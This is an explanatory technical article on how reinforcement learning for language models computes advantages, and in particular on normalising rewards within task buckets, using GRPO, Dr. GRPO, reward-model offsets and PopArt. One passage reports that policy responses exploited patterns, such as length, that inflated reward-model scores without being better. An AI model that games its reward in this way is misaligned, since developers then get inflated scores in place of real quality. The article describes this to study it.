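# Normalising rewards within task categories in reinforcement learning

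## What is an advantage, and where do task buckets come in?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a grader scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Large language models usually go through this stage late in training, after they have learned to predict text and imitate worked examples. Developers now train on many kinds of task at once during this stage, such as mathematics, programming, summarisation and multi-step tool use. Each kind has its own grader, so a score of 0.4 can be excellent on one and poor on another.

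Normalising rewards within task categories is a common remedy. The developer groups the training examples by type of task and rescales each group's rewards using the group's average score or the spread of its scores. The rescaling happens in the step where the algorithm turns rewards into advantages, before it updates the model.

### One policy-gradient step

The model in training is the *policy*, written $\pi_\theta$. Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and $\pi_\theta(o \mid q)$ is the probability that it answers prompt $q$ with output $o$. One sampled output is a *response*; when the model works as an agent, the whole trajectory of actions counts as one response. A response consists of tokens (words or pieces of words) $o_1, \dots, o_T$, which the model picks one after another, so the log-probability of the response is a sum over its tokens:

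$$\log \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

where $o_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$.

A training step starts with sampling. The algorithm draws some prompts, and the policy writes one or more responses to each. A grader then gives every response a *reward* $R$, which might be 1 or 0 for a right or wrong final answer, or a score from another model. Next the algorithm subtracts a reference value, the *baseline*, which is usually an average of other rewards. The result, often after a division as well, is the *advantage* $A$. Finally the parameters move:

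$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses in the step, $\eta$ is the learning rate (a small number that scales the update), and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q_i)$ is the gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of response $i$ fastest. The reward affects the update only through the advantage $A_i$. A positive advantage pushes the response's log-probability up, a negative one pushes it down, and doubling the advantage doubles the push. A response with zero advantage contributes nothing to the update, even if its reward was high.

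This step takes a few lines of code. In *Lecture 4* of a course on training language models with reinforcement learning, Lambert subtracts the batch's average reward from each reward, multiplies the differences by the log-probabilities, averages the products, and flips the sign because the software minimises its objective.

The logarithm is there for a reason. The aim of training is a high average reward, which for one prompt is $\sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\, R(o)$, a sum over every possible response. Nobody can compute that sum. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

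$$\nabla_\theta \sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\, R(o) = \sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\, R(o)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)$$

and the right-hand side is an average over responses that the policy itself would write. A few samples are enough to estimate it. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled response leaves this average unchanged, which is what permits the subtraction in the first place.

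### The GRPO and Dr. GRPO formulas

Where should the baseline come from? Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for a long time the usual algorithm for language models, gets it from a value model, a second network that learns to predict future reward. That network is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped it and introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes several responses to the same prompt and their average reward serves as the baseline. With $G$ responses and rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

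$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. This is a *z-score*: a value minus the mean of its pool, divided by the standard deviation of that pool. Every token of response $i$ receives the same $A_i$. The DeepSeekMath run used 64 responses per prompt. If all of them earn the same reward, numerator and denominator are both zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator; Lambert lists the undefined advantages that otherwise result among the common silent bugs.

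GRPO then puts this advantage into an objective with some safeguards around it, and the algorithm adjusts $\theta$ to make the objective as large as possible:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{T_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \Big\{ \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}} \Big\}\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and sampled responses, and $T_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of token $t$ divided by its probability at the time of sampling. The clip function keeps that ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, so a token stops contributing once its probability has moved far enough in the direction set by its advantage. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference model, usually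 the one from before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting.

Clipping matters only when the algorithm takes several updates from the same responses. The DeepSeekMath run took one update per round of sampling, so the ratio was 1 whenever the algorithm computed a gradient. Each update was therefore a plain policy-gradient step with a division by length and a drift penalty.

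Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed to remove two of the divisions. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), replaces the response length $T_i$ with a constant and drops the standard deviation, which leaves

$$A_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)$$

They object that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. Strictly speaking, the group mean depends on the sampled response, because it includes $R_i$. But leaving $R_i$ out only multiplies the advantage by $G/(G-1)$, which is the same for every response when all groups have the same size.

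Both formulas are still in use. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, describes a training procedure that largely follows GRPO. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, then multiplies the result by 6.

### Prompt group, bucket and batch

GRPO takes its mean and its standard deviation from the responses to a single prompt. Nothing in the policy-gradient step requires that. A mean or a standard deviation can come from any of these pools:

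- the *prompt group*: all responses to the same prompt in one training step;
- the *bucket*: all prompts of one kind of task, with their responses (papers also say task, domain or category);
- the *batch*: all responses from all buckets in one training step.

The pools are nested, since each prompt belongs to one bucket and each bucket is part of the batch. The standard deviation of rewards within a prompt group is the *within-prompt spread*. The standard deviation over a bucket or a batch is a *pooled spread*, which also includes variation caused by differences in difficulty between prompts.

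The two statistics do not have to come from the same pool. *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), the report on a model for very long documents, has the clearest example:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(\text{rewards in the prompt group})}{\text{std}(\text{rewards in the bucket})}$$

The bucket here holds all responses from the same task in the current batch. *OneThinker* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes the same approach for a model that handles images and video, except that its bucket standard deviation is a running average over past steps. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a study of training tricks, combines the prompt-group mean with the standard deviation of the entire batch.

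*AgentRL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a framework for training agents on several tasks together, uses "task advantage normalization", which is easily confused with QwenLong-L1.5's "task-specific advantage estimation". AgentRL takes both the mean and the standard deviation from the task bucket, as *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states in its one-line summary of the method. The inputs also differ. AgentRL normalises advantage estimates for individual tokens, so a long trajectory contributes more values to the bucket than a short one.

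Other systems ignore the kind of task. *When2Think* (2026), which teaches a model how much to reason, samples several responses per prompt. It computes a z-score across the first responses to all the prompts in a mini-batch (a part of the batch), then across the second responses, and so on, so it never compares responses to the same prompt with each other.

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a batch contains two mathematics prompts and two summarisation prompts, with four responses to each. The mathematics rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0 for one prompt and 1, 0, 0, 0 for the other. The summarisation rewards are 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 for an easy document and 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 for a hard one. The best summary of the hard document therefore has a reward of 0.3. The mean reward is 0.2 in its prompt group, 0.3 in its bucket and 0.4 in the batch, and the standard deviations are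 about 0.07, 0.12 and 0.38 respectively.

| Mean from | Standard deviation from | Advantage of the 0.3 summary | Where this combination appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| prompt group | (no division) | +0.10 | Dr. GRPO, from Liu and colleagues |
| prompt group | prompt group | +1.41 | GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* |
| prompt group | bucket | +0.82 | *QwenLong-L1.5*; Feng and colleagues, with a running average |
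| prompt group | batch | +0.26 | *Part I* |
| bucket | bucket | 0 | Zhang and colleagues, on token-level estimates |
| batch | batch | −0.26 | *When2Think*, on slices of a mini-batch |

The response and its reward are the same in every row, yet the update pushes its probability up, leaves it alone or pushes it down. (The last two rows apply the z-score directly to the rewards of the example. AgentRL and When2Think use somewhat different pools, so their exact numbers would differ.)

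"Normalising by bucket" therefore refers to a family of methods that differ in which statistic they take from the bucket. Methods that take the standard deviation can also differ in whether they compute it from raw rewards or from rewards with their prompt mean already subtracted. The documentation of rLLM, a software library for this kind of training, describes an estimator that centres rewards within each group of trajectories, then takes the standard deviation of the centred values. (Its buckets are agent roles, such as solver and judge, rather than kinds of task.) In the example, centring first would shrink the summarisation spread from 0.12 to 0.07, because it removes the difference in mean reward between the easy and the hard document.

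When each prompt has several responses, the task bucket mostly matters for the denominator. The baseline is the mean reward of the responses to one prompt, so it never mixes kinds of task. With only one response per prompt, that mean would equal the reward itself and every advantage would be zero. The mean must then cover several prompts, so the choice between the bucket and the whole batch applies to the baseline as well as the denominator.

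### From one kind of task to many

None of this was pressing when GRPO appeared, because the DeepSeekMath run covered only mathematics, with about 144,000 questions. As late as February 2026, Yang, Wang and colleagues wrote in *When Domains Interact* that most improvements to GRPO had come from work on mathematics and code, and that its behaviour on mixtures had received little attention.

By then developers were already training on mixtures of tasks. NVIDIA had trained its earlier models on different tasks in separate stages, but switched to training on all of them simultaneously with the generation described in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the report on another developer's open model, lists mathematics, code, science, logic, deep research and software engineering in its mixture. The mixture in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) has 21 environments, each a supply of prompts with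 its tools and grader. NVIDIA says it trains on all environments at once because this brought stable gains, while training on a single one caused severe regressions on other benchmarks.

Yang and colleagues' small-scale experiments support mixing, though not for every subject. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science and logic, either mixed together or one after the other. The mixture reached 95% accuracy on logic, compared with 64% for training on science, then mathematics, then logic. On mathematics, the best sequence beat the mixture, 84% to 80%.

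Bucket statistics are worth considering because different tasks can have different graders. Mixing tasks doesn't by itself require bucket statistics. The procedure in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* covers terminal use, search, code, chat, safety and much else, and the GRPO formula it largely follows has no term for the kind of task. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a run with a batch size of 8,192 and 16 responses per prompt, in which each environment's own verifier or reward model scores its responses. *GoLongRL* (2026), on reasoning over long documents, uses exact match for some tasks and graded measures of overlap or ranking quality for others, and all of those scores contribute to the same update.

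## Why can raw rewards from different kinds of task not be compared?

An algorithm can average an F1 score, a box overlap and a pass or fail from a unit test, because all of them reach the update as numbers, but the average is hard to interpret. The graders measure in different units, some tasks are harder than others, some graders spread their scores more widely, and all of this changes as the policy learns. A mixture of tasks can have any one of these problems without the others. For instance, two tasks that share a grader have the same units, but one may still be much harder.

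### Different units

*GoLongRL* divides its 22,965 training samples into nine tasks and rewards each task with a metric suited to it, because a single right-or-wrong grader would discard information. For example, a ranking with two items swapped is better than a random one, but exact match would give both zero.

| What the task trains | Reward function | What the reward measures | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
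| Finding a specific fact | Exact match | whether the answer equals the reference | 7,908 |
| Comprehension and reasoning | Multiple-choice accuracy | whether the chosen option is right | 6,808 |
| Exhaustive retrieval | Token F1 | word overlap, with penalties for both omissions and extras | 3,478 |
| Numerical reasoning | Mathematical verification | whether the result is equivalent to the reference | 3,054 |
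| Extraction from several tables | Intersection over union (IoU) | shared entries as a fraction of all entries in either answer | 937 |
| Matching fragments, inferring rules | Substring match | whether the reference text occurs in the answer | 360 |
| Putting items in order | Pairwise comparison | correctness of the order, pair by pair | 180 |
| Graded ranking | NDCG | ranking quality, with most weight on the top places | 120 |
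| Summarising long documents | ROUGE-L | longest word sequence in common with a reference summary | 120 |

Most of these rewards run from 0 to 1, but the same score can mean different things on different tasks. A good summary may score only 0.4 on ROUGE-L, because two competent summaries of one document rarely share most of their wording. Exact match can't give a single response 0.4, since it scores each one either 0 or 1. The lowest possible score also differs between tasks. If one of three documents is relevant, the worst ranking places it last. The standard NDCG formula divides the document's relevance by $\log_2(\text{position}+1)$, so that ranking still scores $1/\log_2 4 = 0.5$.

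The rewards that Feng and colleagues use for images and video have different maximums. Drawing a box around an object earns the overlap with the correct box, which is at most 1. Locating an event in both time and space earns the sum of two overlaps, which is at most 2. The reward for segmenting an object is a sum of terms that are each at most 1, with three terms for an image and four for a video, so a half-right video segmentation can outscore a perfect box. Some of the terms also depend on a constant that the developers picked. A predicted point at distance $d$ from its target earns $\exp(-d^2/2s^2)$ with $s = 50$, which gives 0.61 at a distance of 50. With $s = 25$, the same point would earn 0.14.

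### Different difficulty

Mean rewards can differ widely between kinds of task even when the same grader scores them all. In *DISCO Balances the Scales*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with half a billion parameters on four kinds of task in equal parts, with a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. After training, the model got 89.6% of film-review classifications right, 57.9% of the problems in GSM8K (school mathematics), 47.4% of the reasoning questions in ARC, 23.8% of the problems in MATH (harder mathematics) and 14.9% of the open-domain questions in Natural Questions. These are test scores, but with a 0/1 reward, accuracy on a set of prompts is also the policy's mean reward on them.

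Eight correct responses out of sixteen would be a bad result for classifying film reviews but a remarkable one on Natural Questions. Part of the gap comes from how often guesses are right. A film review is either positive or negative, so guessing earns about 0.5 on average, whereas guessing the answer to an open question earns almost nothing.

Zhou and colleagues classify both GSM8K and MATH as mathematical reasoning, yet their means differ by 34 points. A mathematics category would therefore still mix tasks of very different difficulty.

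### Different spread

A 0/1 reward with success rate $p$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which reaches its maximum of 0.5 at $p = 0.5$. A graded score that always lies between 0.2 and 0.4 has a standard deviation of at most 0.1. If an algorithm only subtracts the prompt's mean reward, as Dr. GRPO does, a right answer to a mathematics prompt that the model solves half the time gets an advantage of +0.5, while the best of a set of summaries scored between 0.2 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.3, gets at most +0.1.

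Feng and colleagues describe this imbalance. They say that without division by a standard deviation, sparse rewards, such as those for mathematics, dominate the update, while dense rewards with a small range, such as those for locating objects, lose influence. *GoLongRL* makes the opposite claim in its appendix, that graded metrics such as F1 and NDCG vary more than 0/1 rewards and produce larger gradients.

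For rewards between 0 and 1 with the same mean, the second claim can't be right. Such a reward satisfies $R^2 \le R$, so with mean $m$ its variance is

$$\mathbb{E}[R^2] - m^2 \;\le\; m - m^2 = m(1-m)$$

and a 0/1 reward reaches this limit exactly. But the means are usually not the same. A 0/1 task that the policy solves 98% of the time has a standard deviation of 0.14, while F1 scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 have one of 0.29. In the *GoLongRL* data, a 4-billion-parameter model solved about 31% of the samples on every attempt and 11% on none, and a 0/1 prompt of either sort has no within-prompt spread at all. Graded tasks could well vary more in that mixture. The type of metric alone doesn't tell a developer which tasks will dominate; that takes a measurement on the actual policy.

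### Drift

It also takes repeated measurement, because the policy changes. *Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026), a paper on choosing training prompts, points out that a useful prompt can become too easy, while one the model could never solve can become useful. It adds that training partly causes these changes, because the prompts in each batch influence which prompts are hard later. A developer therefore can't work out the schedule in advance.

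In a hypothetical case with two tasks scored 0 or 1, the success rate rises from 80% to 98% on classification and from 5% to 50% on proof-writing during training. The standard deviation of the rewards falls from 0.40 to 0.14 for classification and rises from 0.22 to 0.50 for proof-writing. A conversion factor fixed before training would be wrong by a factor of more than six by the end, although neither grader changed. Feng and colleagues keep a running estimate for each task for this reason.

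### Reward models have no zero point

With verifiers and overlap metrics, one can at least look up what a score of 0 means. Many reward models lack even that. Developers usually train them on comparisons, in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical method for ranking competitors such as sports teams, connects these choices to scores. If $r(q, o)$ is the score of response $o$ to prompt $q$, the probability that an annotator prefers $o_1$ to $o_2$ is

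$$P(o_1 \succ o_2 \mid q) = \sigma\big(r(q,o_1) - r(q,o_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. Now add a constant $c(q)$ to every score for prompt $q$, so that $r'(q,o) = r(q,o) + c(q)$. Then

$$r'(q,o_1) - r'(q,o_2) = r(q,o_1) + c(q) - r(q,o_2) - c(q) = r(q,o_1) - r(q,o_2)$$

$$\Rightarrow \quad P'(o_1 \succ o_2 \mid q) = P(o_1 \succ o_2 \mid q)$$

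Scores of 2 and 1 imply a 73% preference for the higher-scoring response, and so do scores of 102 and 101, because adding the same constant to both scores leaves their difference unchanged. The constant can be different for every prompt, so a reward model that adds 5 to all code and subtracts 3 from all poetry fits the comparisons exactly as well as one that does neither. Since the comparisons don't determine these constants, they depend on the network's starting point and on how it generalises. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and its effect on later training, and warns against treating the raw score as an absolute measure.

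Differences between scores do have a unit, which depends on how much annotators disagree. The comparisons determine the size of the gaps in this unit, since doubling all the scores would turn that 73% into 88%. This assumes that each annotator perceives quality with some personal error, and that the difference between two such errors follows the same distribution for all prompts and responses (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*). If annotators agree more readily about code than about poems, the fitted gaps for code will be wider even where the differences in quality are no greater.

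One way to determine the constants is to compare responses to different prompts, since $c(q_1)$ and $c(q_2)$ then no longer cancel. Sun and colleagues argue for such comparisons, though their aim is to make the reward model more accurate. They find no inherent advantage in restricting annotators to pairs from one prompt. When the tasks are very different, such as writing a proof and writing a poem, it's less clear what the annotator would be judging.

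Peng, Song and colleagues (2023) found offsets of this kind in practice before GRPO existed. In *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal*, they had comparisons from 61 kinds of task, and their reward model's mean scores varied markedly from task to task. Its score distributions for code generation and question answering were clearly different, although they had expected the two to cover roughly the same range. They worried that the policy might carry the patterns of high-scoring code answers over into question answering, but they do not report measuring this effect.

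To fix this, they changed how the reward model is trained. The new model estimates how much better a response is than the expected response to its prompt, and the loss has two extra terms that discourage preferred responses from scoring above 2.5 and rejected ones from scoring below −2.5. These terms depend on the scores themselves and not only on their difference, so adding a constant to both scores now changes the loss. For a given gap, the terms are smallest when the two scores are equally far from zero on opposite sides. Accuracy at ranking pairs barely changed, at 75.3% compared with 74.8% for the ordinary model.

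The policy did better when trained on the new scores. GPT-4 compared its responses with those of the model from before reinforcement learning. The policy trained on the ordinary reward model won 12.7% of comparisons and lost 12.6%, while the policy trained on the new one won 14.9% and lost 10.4%. The rest were ties. These results don't show how much of the gain came from removing offsets between tasks, because the experiment replaced the whole reward model. Normalising the ordinary scores with a moving average did not fix the instability.

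Scores were uneven again in a later project, *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which used a different type of grader. Its reward model compares each response with a reference, and a score of 0.5 means that the two are equally good. This score meant different things in different tasks, because the reference was a correct answer for reasoning tasks and the best of several samples from an earlier version of the model for other tasks. The team wanted to train on the prompts with the lowest scores, so it normalised scores within each domain to choose prompts, rather than to compute advantages. Without this step, the selection would have favoured domains where the reward model happened to give low scores.

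Shen and colleagues also found that high scores could be misleading. About 90% of their new prompts scored above 0.5, but many of the responses they read were worse than the references and contained patterns that merely inflated the score. Response length is a well-known example. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) fitted the relation between length and score in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, and found that the score rose steeply and almost linearly with length for short responses, then flattened out for longer ones. Tasks differ in how long their answers usually are, so a bias like this would be enough to give them different mean scores.

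The harm done by an offset $c(q)$ depends on the baseline. When the policy generates several responses to each prompt, subtracting their mean reward removes $c(q)$ completely. Subtracting a bucket mean removes only the average of $c(q)$ over the bucket, and subtracting a batch mean leaves the differences between tasks in the advantages.

### Measuring the imbalance

Subtracting each prompt's mean reward does not remove differences in spread between tasks, and *GoLongRL* measures how large those differences are. It computes the advantages for one set of responses from the nine tasks in three ways, and averages their absolute values within each task. It then calculates the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the nine task averages divided by their mean. This would be zero if the average absolute advantage were the same in every task.

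| How the advantage is computed | Coefficient of variation across tasks |
|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO: subtract the prompt mean | 0.54 |
| GRPO: also divide by the prompt group's standard deviation | 0.34 |
| *GoLongRL*: divide by a typical within-prompt spread for the task instead | 0.18 |

The figure of 0.54 confirms that raw rewards differ substantially in spread in a realistic mixture. GRPO's figure is 0.34 rather than zero, even though its z-scores have the same standard deviation in every group whose rewards are not all equal. One reason is that a group with identical rewards has only zero advantages, and tasks differ in how many such groups they have. Another is that the mean absolute z-score is smaller in lopsided groups. With 0/1 rewards and a success rate of $p$ in the group, it is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 1 when half the responses are right and 0.48 when only one in sixteen is.

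The 0.18 is weaker evidence for the task-level method than the ranking suggests. The method divides by the root mean square of the within-prompt standard deviations, so the root mean square of the advantages is 1 in every task, whatever the rewards were. Mean absolute advantages can then differ between tasks only because their distributions have different shapes, so a low number was almost guaranteed. The measurement also comes from a single pass, before any drift, and it covers only the size of the advantages, which is one of several things that determine the size of a gradient.

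### What a common scale leaves undecided

Dividing each task's rewards by their standard deviation puts all tasks on one scale by assuming that one standard deviation is worth the same in every task. In mathematics, one standard deviation may be half the difference in reward between a wrong answer and a right one. In summarisation, it may reflect only noise in the grader or a difference in wording that no reader would notice, but the division still enlarges it.

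Rescaling also doesn't make an inaccurate grader more accurate. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a training procedure that excludes mathematics and competitive programming from its reward-model stage because verifiers are more reliable for those tasks. In early experiments, including mathematics prompts in that stage lowered performance on a competition benchmark by 2%. A z-score would have put the reward model's unreliable mathematics scores on the same scale as its reliable scores for other tasks.

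Putting rewards on the same scale also doesn't give each kind of task equal influence on training, because some kinds have more prompts. *GoLongRL* draws prompts uniformly from its whole dataset, which has about 66 times as many exact-match prompts as ranking prompts, and normalisation doesn't change that ratio. Zhou and colleagues varied the mix of tasks under ordinary GRPO, which computes z-scores for every prompt. When they raised the share of open-domain questions from a quarter to three quarters, accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 14.9% to 16.6%, and all four other test scores fell slightly.

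Someone has to decide separately how much each task should count, based on what the model is for. Zhou and colleagues do this with an explicit weight. If a domain supplies a fraction $p_d$ of the prompts, their preferred version multiplies its rewards by $\log(1 + 1/p_d)$, so a prompt from a domain with 8.3% of the data counts about three times as much as one from a domain with 75%. With a simpler weight of $1/p_d$, it would count about nine times as much. Both versions subtract the prompt's mean reward but don't divide by the prompt group's standard deviation, which would cancel the weight.

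## What do subtracting a mean and dividing by a spread do to the update?

Subtracting a mean changes how noisy the update is but not its average direction over many samples, whichever group of rewards the mean comes from. Dividing by a spread can also change the average direction, because it sets how much one unit of reward counts on each prompt or task.

### Why a baseline leaves the average update alone

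Take one prompt $q$ and subtract the same number $b$ from the reward of every response to it. The contribution of a response $o$ to the update changes by $-b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)$. The average of this change over the policy's own responses is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_o\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\big] = b\sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = b\sum_o \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

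The second equality holds because a probability times the gradient of its logarithm is the gradient of the probability. The last steps hold because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, whatever the parameters are. So $b$ can be any number, and can differ between prompts, as long as it doesn't depend on the response. For example, it can be the true mean reward of the prompt, the bucket or the batch.

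The average push from $b$ is zero even when $b$ is so high that every response gets a negative advantage and the algorithm pushes down everything it samples. Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, X with probability 0.8 and Y with probability 0.2, and that the policy has a single parameter $z$, the log-odds of X. Raising $z$ by a small amount raises the log-probability of X by 0.2 times that amount and lowers that of Y by 0.8 times that amount. With an advantage of −1 for both responses, 80% of the samples push $z$ down by 0.2 and the other 20% push it up by 0.8. The pushes from X are more frequent but proportionally smaller, so they cancel those from Y on average, since $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.2 \times 0.8$.

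Liu and colleagues prove the result token by token, so the baseline for a token can depend on all earlier tokens as well as the prompt, but not on the token itself. PPO's value model provides such a baseline.

A bucket mean, like a prompt mean, includes the reward of the response it is subtracted from. This only rescales the expected gradient, by $1 - 1/n$ for a pool of $n$ responses. The factor differs slightly between buckets of different sizes, but the shrinkage is only 1% for a bucket of 100 responses.

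The proof covers the average update under a plain policy-gradient step. *QwenLong-L1.5* and *GoLongRL* both stay close to that setting, because they take a single update from each round of sampling and clipping never takes effect. Other parts of the loss can break the cancellation. For example, dividing each response's contribution by its own length makes the factor in front of the gradient depend on the response again. Real training runs also take finite steps from few samples, so the baseline can still change what the policy learns.

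### How much noise each mean leaves behind

The two mathematics prompts from the earlier invented batch can serve again, here as A and B, together with new scores for two summarisation prompts, C and D:

- A: 1, 1, 1, 0
- B: 1, 0, 0, 0
- C: 0.30, 0.26, 0.24, 0.20
- D: 0.40, 0.36, 0.34, 0.30

The prompt means are 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.35. The mathematics bucket has a mean of 0.50, the summary bucket 0.30 and the whole batch 0.40. (All standard deviations below are population values, which divide by the number of rewards and not by one fewer.)

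The best summary of C scores 0.30, which is 0.10 below the batch mean. Write $\mu_q$ for the prompt mean, $m_k$ for the bucket mean and $m$ for the batch mean. The gap then splits into three parts:

$$\underbrace{R - m}_{-0.10} = \underbrace{(R - \mu_q)}_{+0.05} + \underbrace{(\mu_q - m_k)}_{-0.05} + \underbrace{(m_k - m)}_{-0.10}$$

The summary scores 0.05 above the average response to C. Responses to C score 0.05 below the average for its bucket because the document is harder, and summaries score 0.10 below the batch average. Subtracting the prompt mean leaves only the +0.05, which compares this summary with other summaries of the same document. Subtracting the bucket mean also leaves in the document's difficulty, and here the two cancel to zero. Subtracting the batch mean leaves in all three differences, which add up to −0.10.

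The difficulty of C and the gap between the two kinds of task are the same for all four responses to C, so according to the proof they don't affect the update on average. In any one step, they only add noise to it.

The same split works for variances, and it shows how large this noise is. Square $R - m_k$ and average over the bucket. The cross term disappears, because $R - \mu_q$ averages to zero within each prompt. With the same number of responses for every prompt, this leaves

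$$\underbrace{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}^2}_{\text{whole bucket}} = \underbrace{\text{mean}_q\big(\sigma_q^2\big)}_{\text{within prompts}} + \underbrace{\text{mean}_q\big((\mu_q - m_k)^2\big)}_{\text{between prompts}}$$

where $\sigma_q$ is the within-prompt spread. For the summaries this reads $0.0038 = 0.0013 + 0.0025$, and for mathematics $0.25 = 0.1875 + 0.0625$. About two thirds of the variance in the summary bucket comes from one document being easier than the other, compared with a quarter in the mathematics bucket.

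To get from rewards to gradients, look at the average squared size of one response's contribution. If the size of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is unrelated to the reward, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big\|^2 = \big(\sigma_q^2 + (\mu_q - b)^2\big)\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big\|^2$$

which is smallest when $b$ equals the prompt mean. (If the size does vary with the reward, the best baseline is a weighted average of the rewards, with the squared gradient norms as weights.) Averaged over the prompts in a bucket, the factor in front is the within-prompt variance for a prompt mean and the pooled variance for a bucket mean. A batch mean adds the squared distance between the two averages, $(m_k - m)^2$.

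For the summaries, this factor is 0.0138 with the batch mean, 0.0038 with the bucket mean and 0.0013 with the prompt mean. For mathematics, it is 0.26, 0.25 and 0.19. Switching from the batch mean to the bucket mean therefore reduces the factor by almost three quarters for summaries but by only 4% for mathematics. A bucket baseline helps most on tasks whose average is far from the batch average relative to their own spread. Prompt means reduce the factor further in theory, but a mean of four rewards is a rough estimate, and its error cancels some of the gain.

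### Dividing by a bucket's spread reweights the tasks

Let $J_k$ be the policy's average reward on bucket $k$ and $p_k$ the share of prompts that come from it. Without any division, the expected update follows the gradient of $\sum_k p_k J_k$, the plain average reward. If the algorithm divides every advantage in bucket $k$ by $\sigma_k$, the expected update becomes

$$\sum_k \frac{p_k}{\sigma_k}\,\nabla_\theta J_k$$

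If the current values of $\sigma_k$ are held fixed, this is the gradient of a weighted sum in which each bucket has an extra weight of $1/\sigma_k$. In the example, the pooled spread is 0.50 for mathematics and 0.062 for summaries, so the weights are 2.0 and 16.2. A rise of 0.062 in the average summary score now counts as much as a rise of 50 percentage points in the success rate on mathematics. A developer could get the same expected direction without normalisation by multiplying the raw summary scores by 8.1.

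Dividing by the spread of the whole batch gives every response the same denominator, so it changes the length of the step, as a different learning rate would, without changing the relative weights of the responses. Optimisers such as Adam, which divide the gradient by a running estimate of its size, cancel much of this change in length.

The weights change as the policy learns. For the hypothetical classification task whose success rate climbs from 80% to 98%, the weight rises from 2.5 to 7.1, so each point of accuracy counts for more as the policy has less left to learn from the task. Whether this matters depends on how much the tasks compete. If one policy could reach the maximum reward on every task, it would be the best policy under any set of positive weights. When tasks pull the parameters in different directions, changing the weights changes the compromise between them, and a training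 run that stops early will have made more progress on the heavily weighted tasks.

Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, when they trained a single agent on 57 Atari video games with very different scoring systems. The size of each update was proportional to the size of the returns (the discounted sums of future rewards), so some games had far more influence than others. The size of the returns depends on how many points an event earns, how often such events happen, and how well the agent already plays. At the time, researchers usually clipped every reward to a small range. Clipping addresses only the first of these causes, and it also changes the goal. If all rewards are positive, for instance, an agent trained on clipped rewards learns to score often rather than to score highly.

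PopArt keeps a running mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of the returns for each game, and a value network predicts the normalised return $n(s)$ from the current state $s$ of the game. With $G$ for the observed return, the advantage is

$$\frac{G - \mu_k}{\sigma_k} - n(s) = \frac{G - v(s)}{\sigma_k}, \qquad v(s) = \sigma_k\, n(s) + \mu_k$$

The right-hand side is the same expression rearranged, with $v(s)$ as the prediction in the game's original units. The game's mean drops out because the predicted return for the specific state serves as the baseline, while the game's spread remains in the denominator. *QwenLong-L1.5* has the same structure, with a prompt mean in place of the value network.

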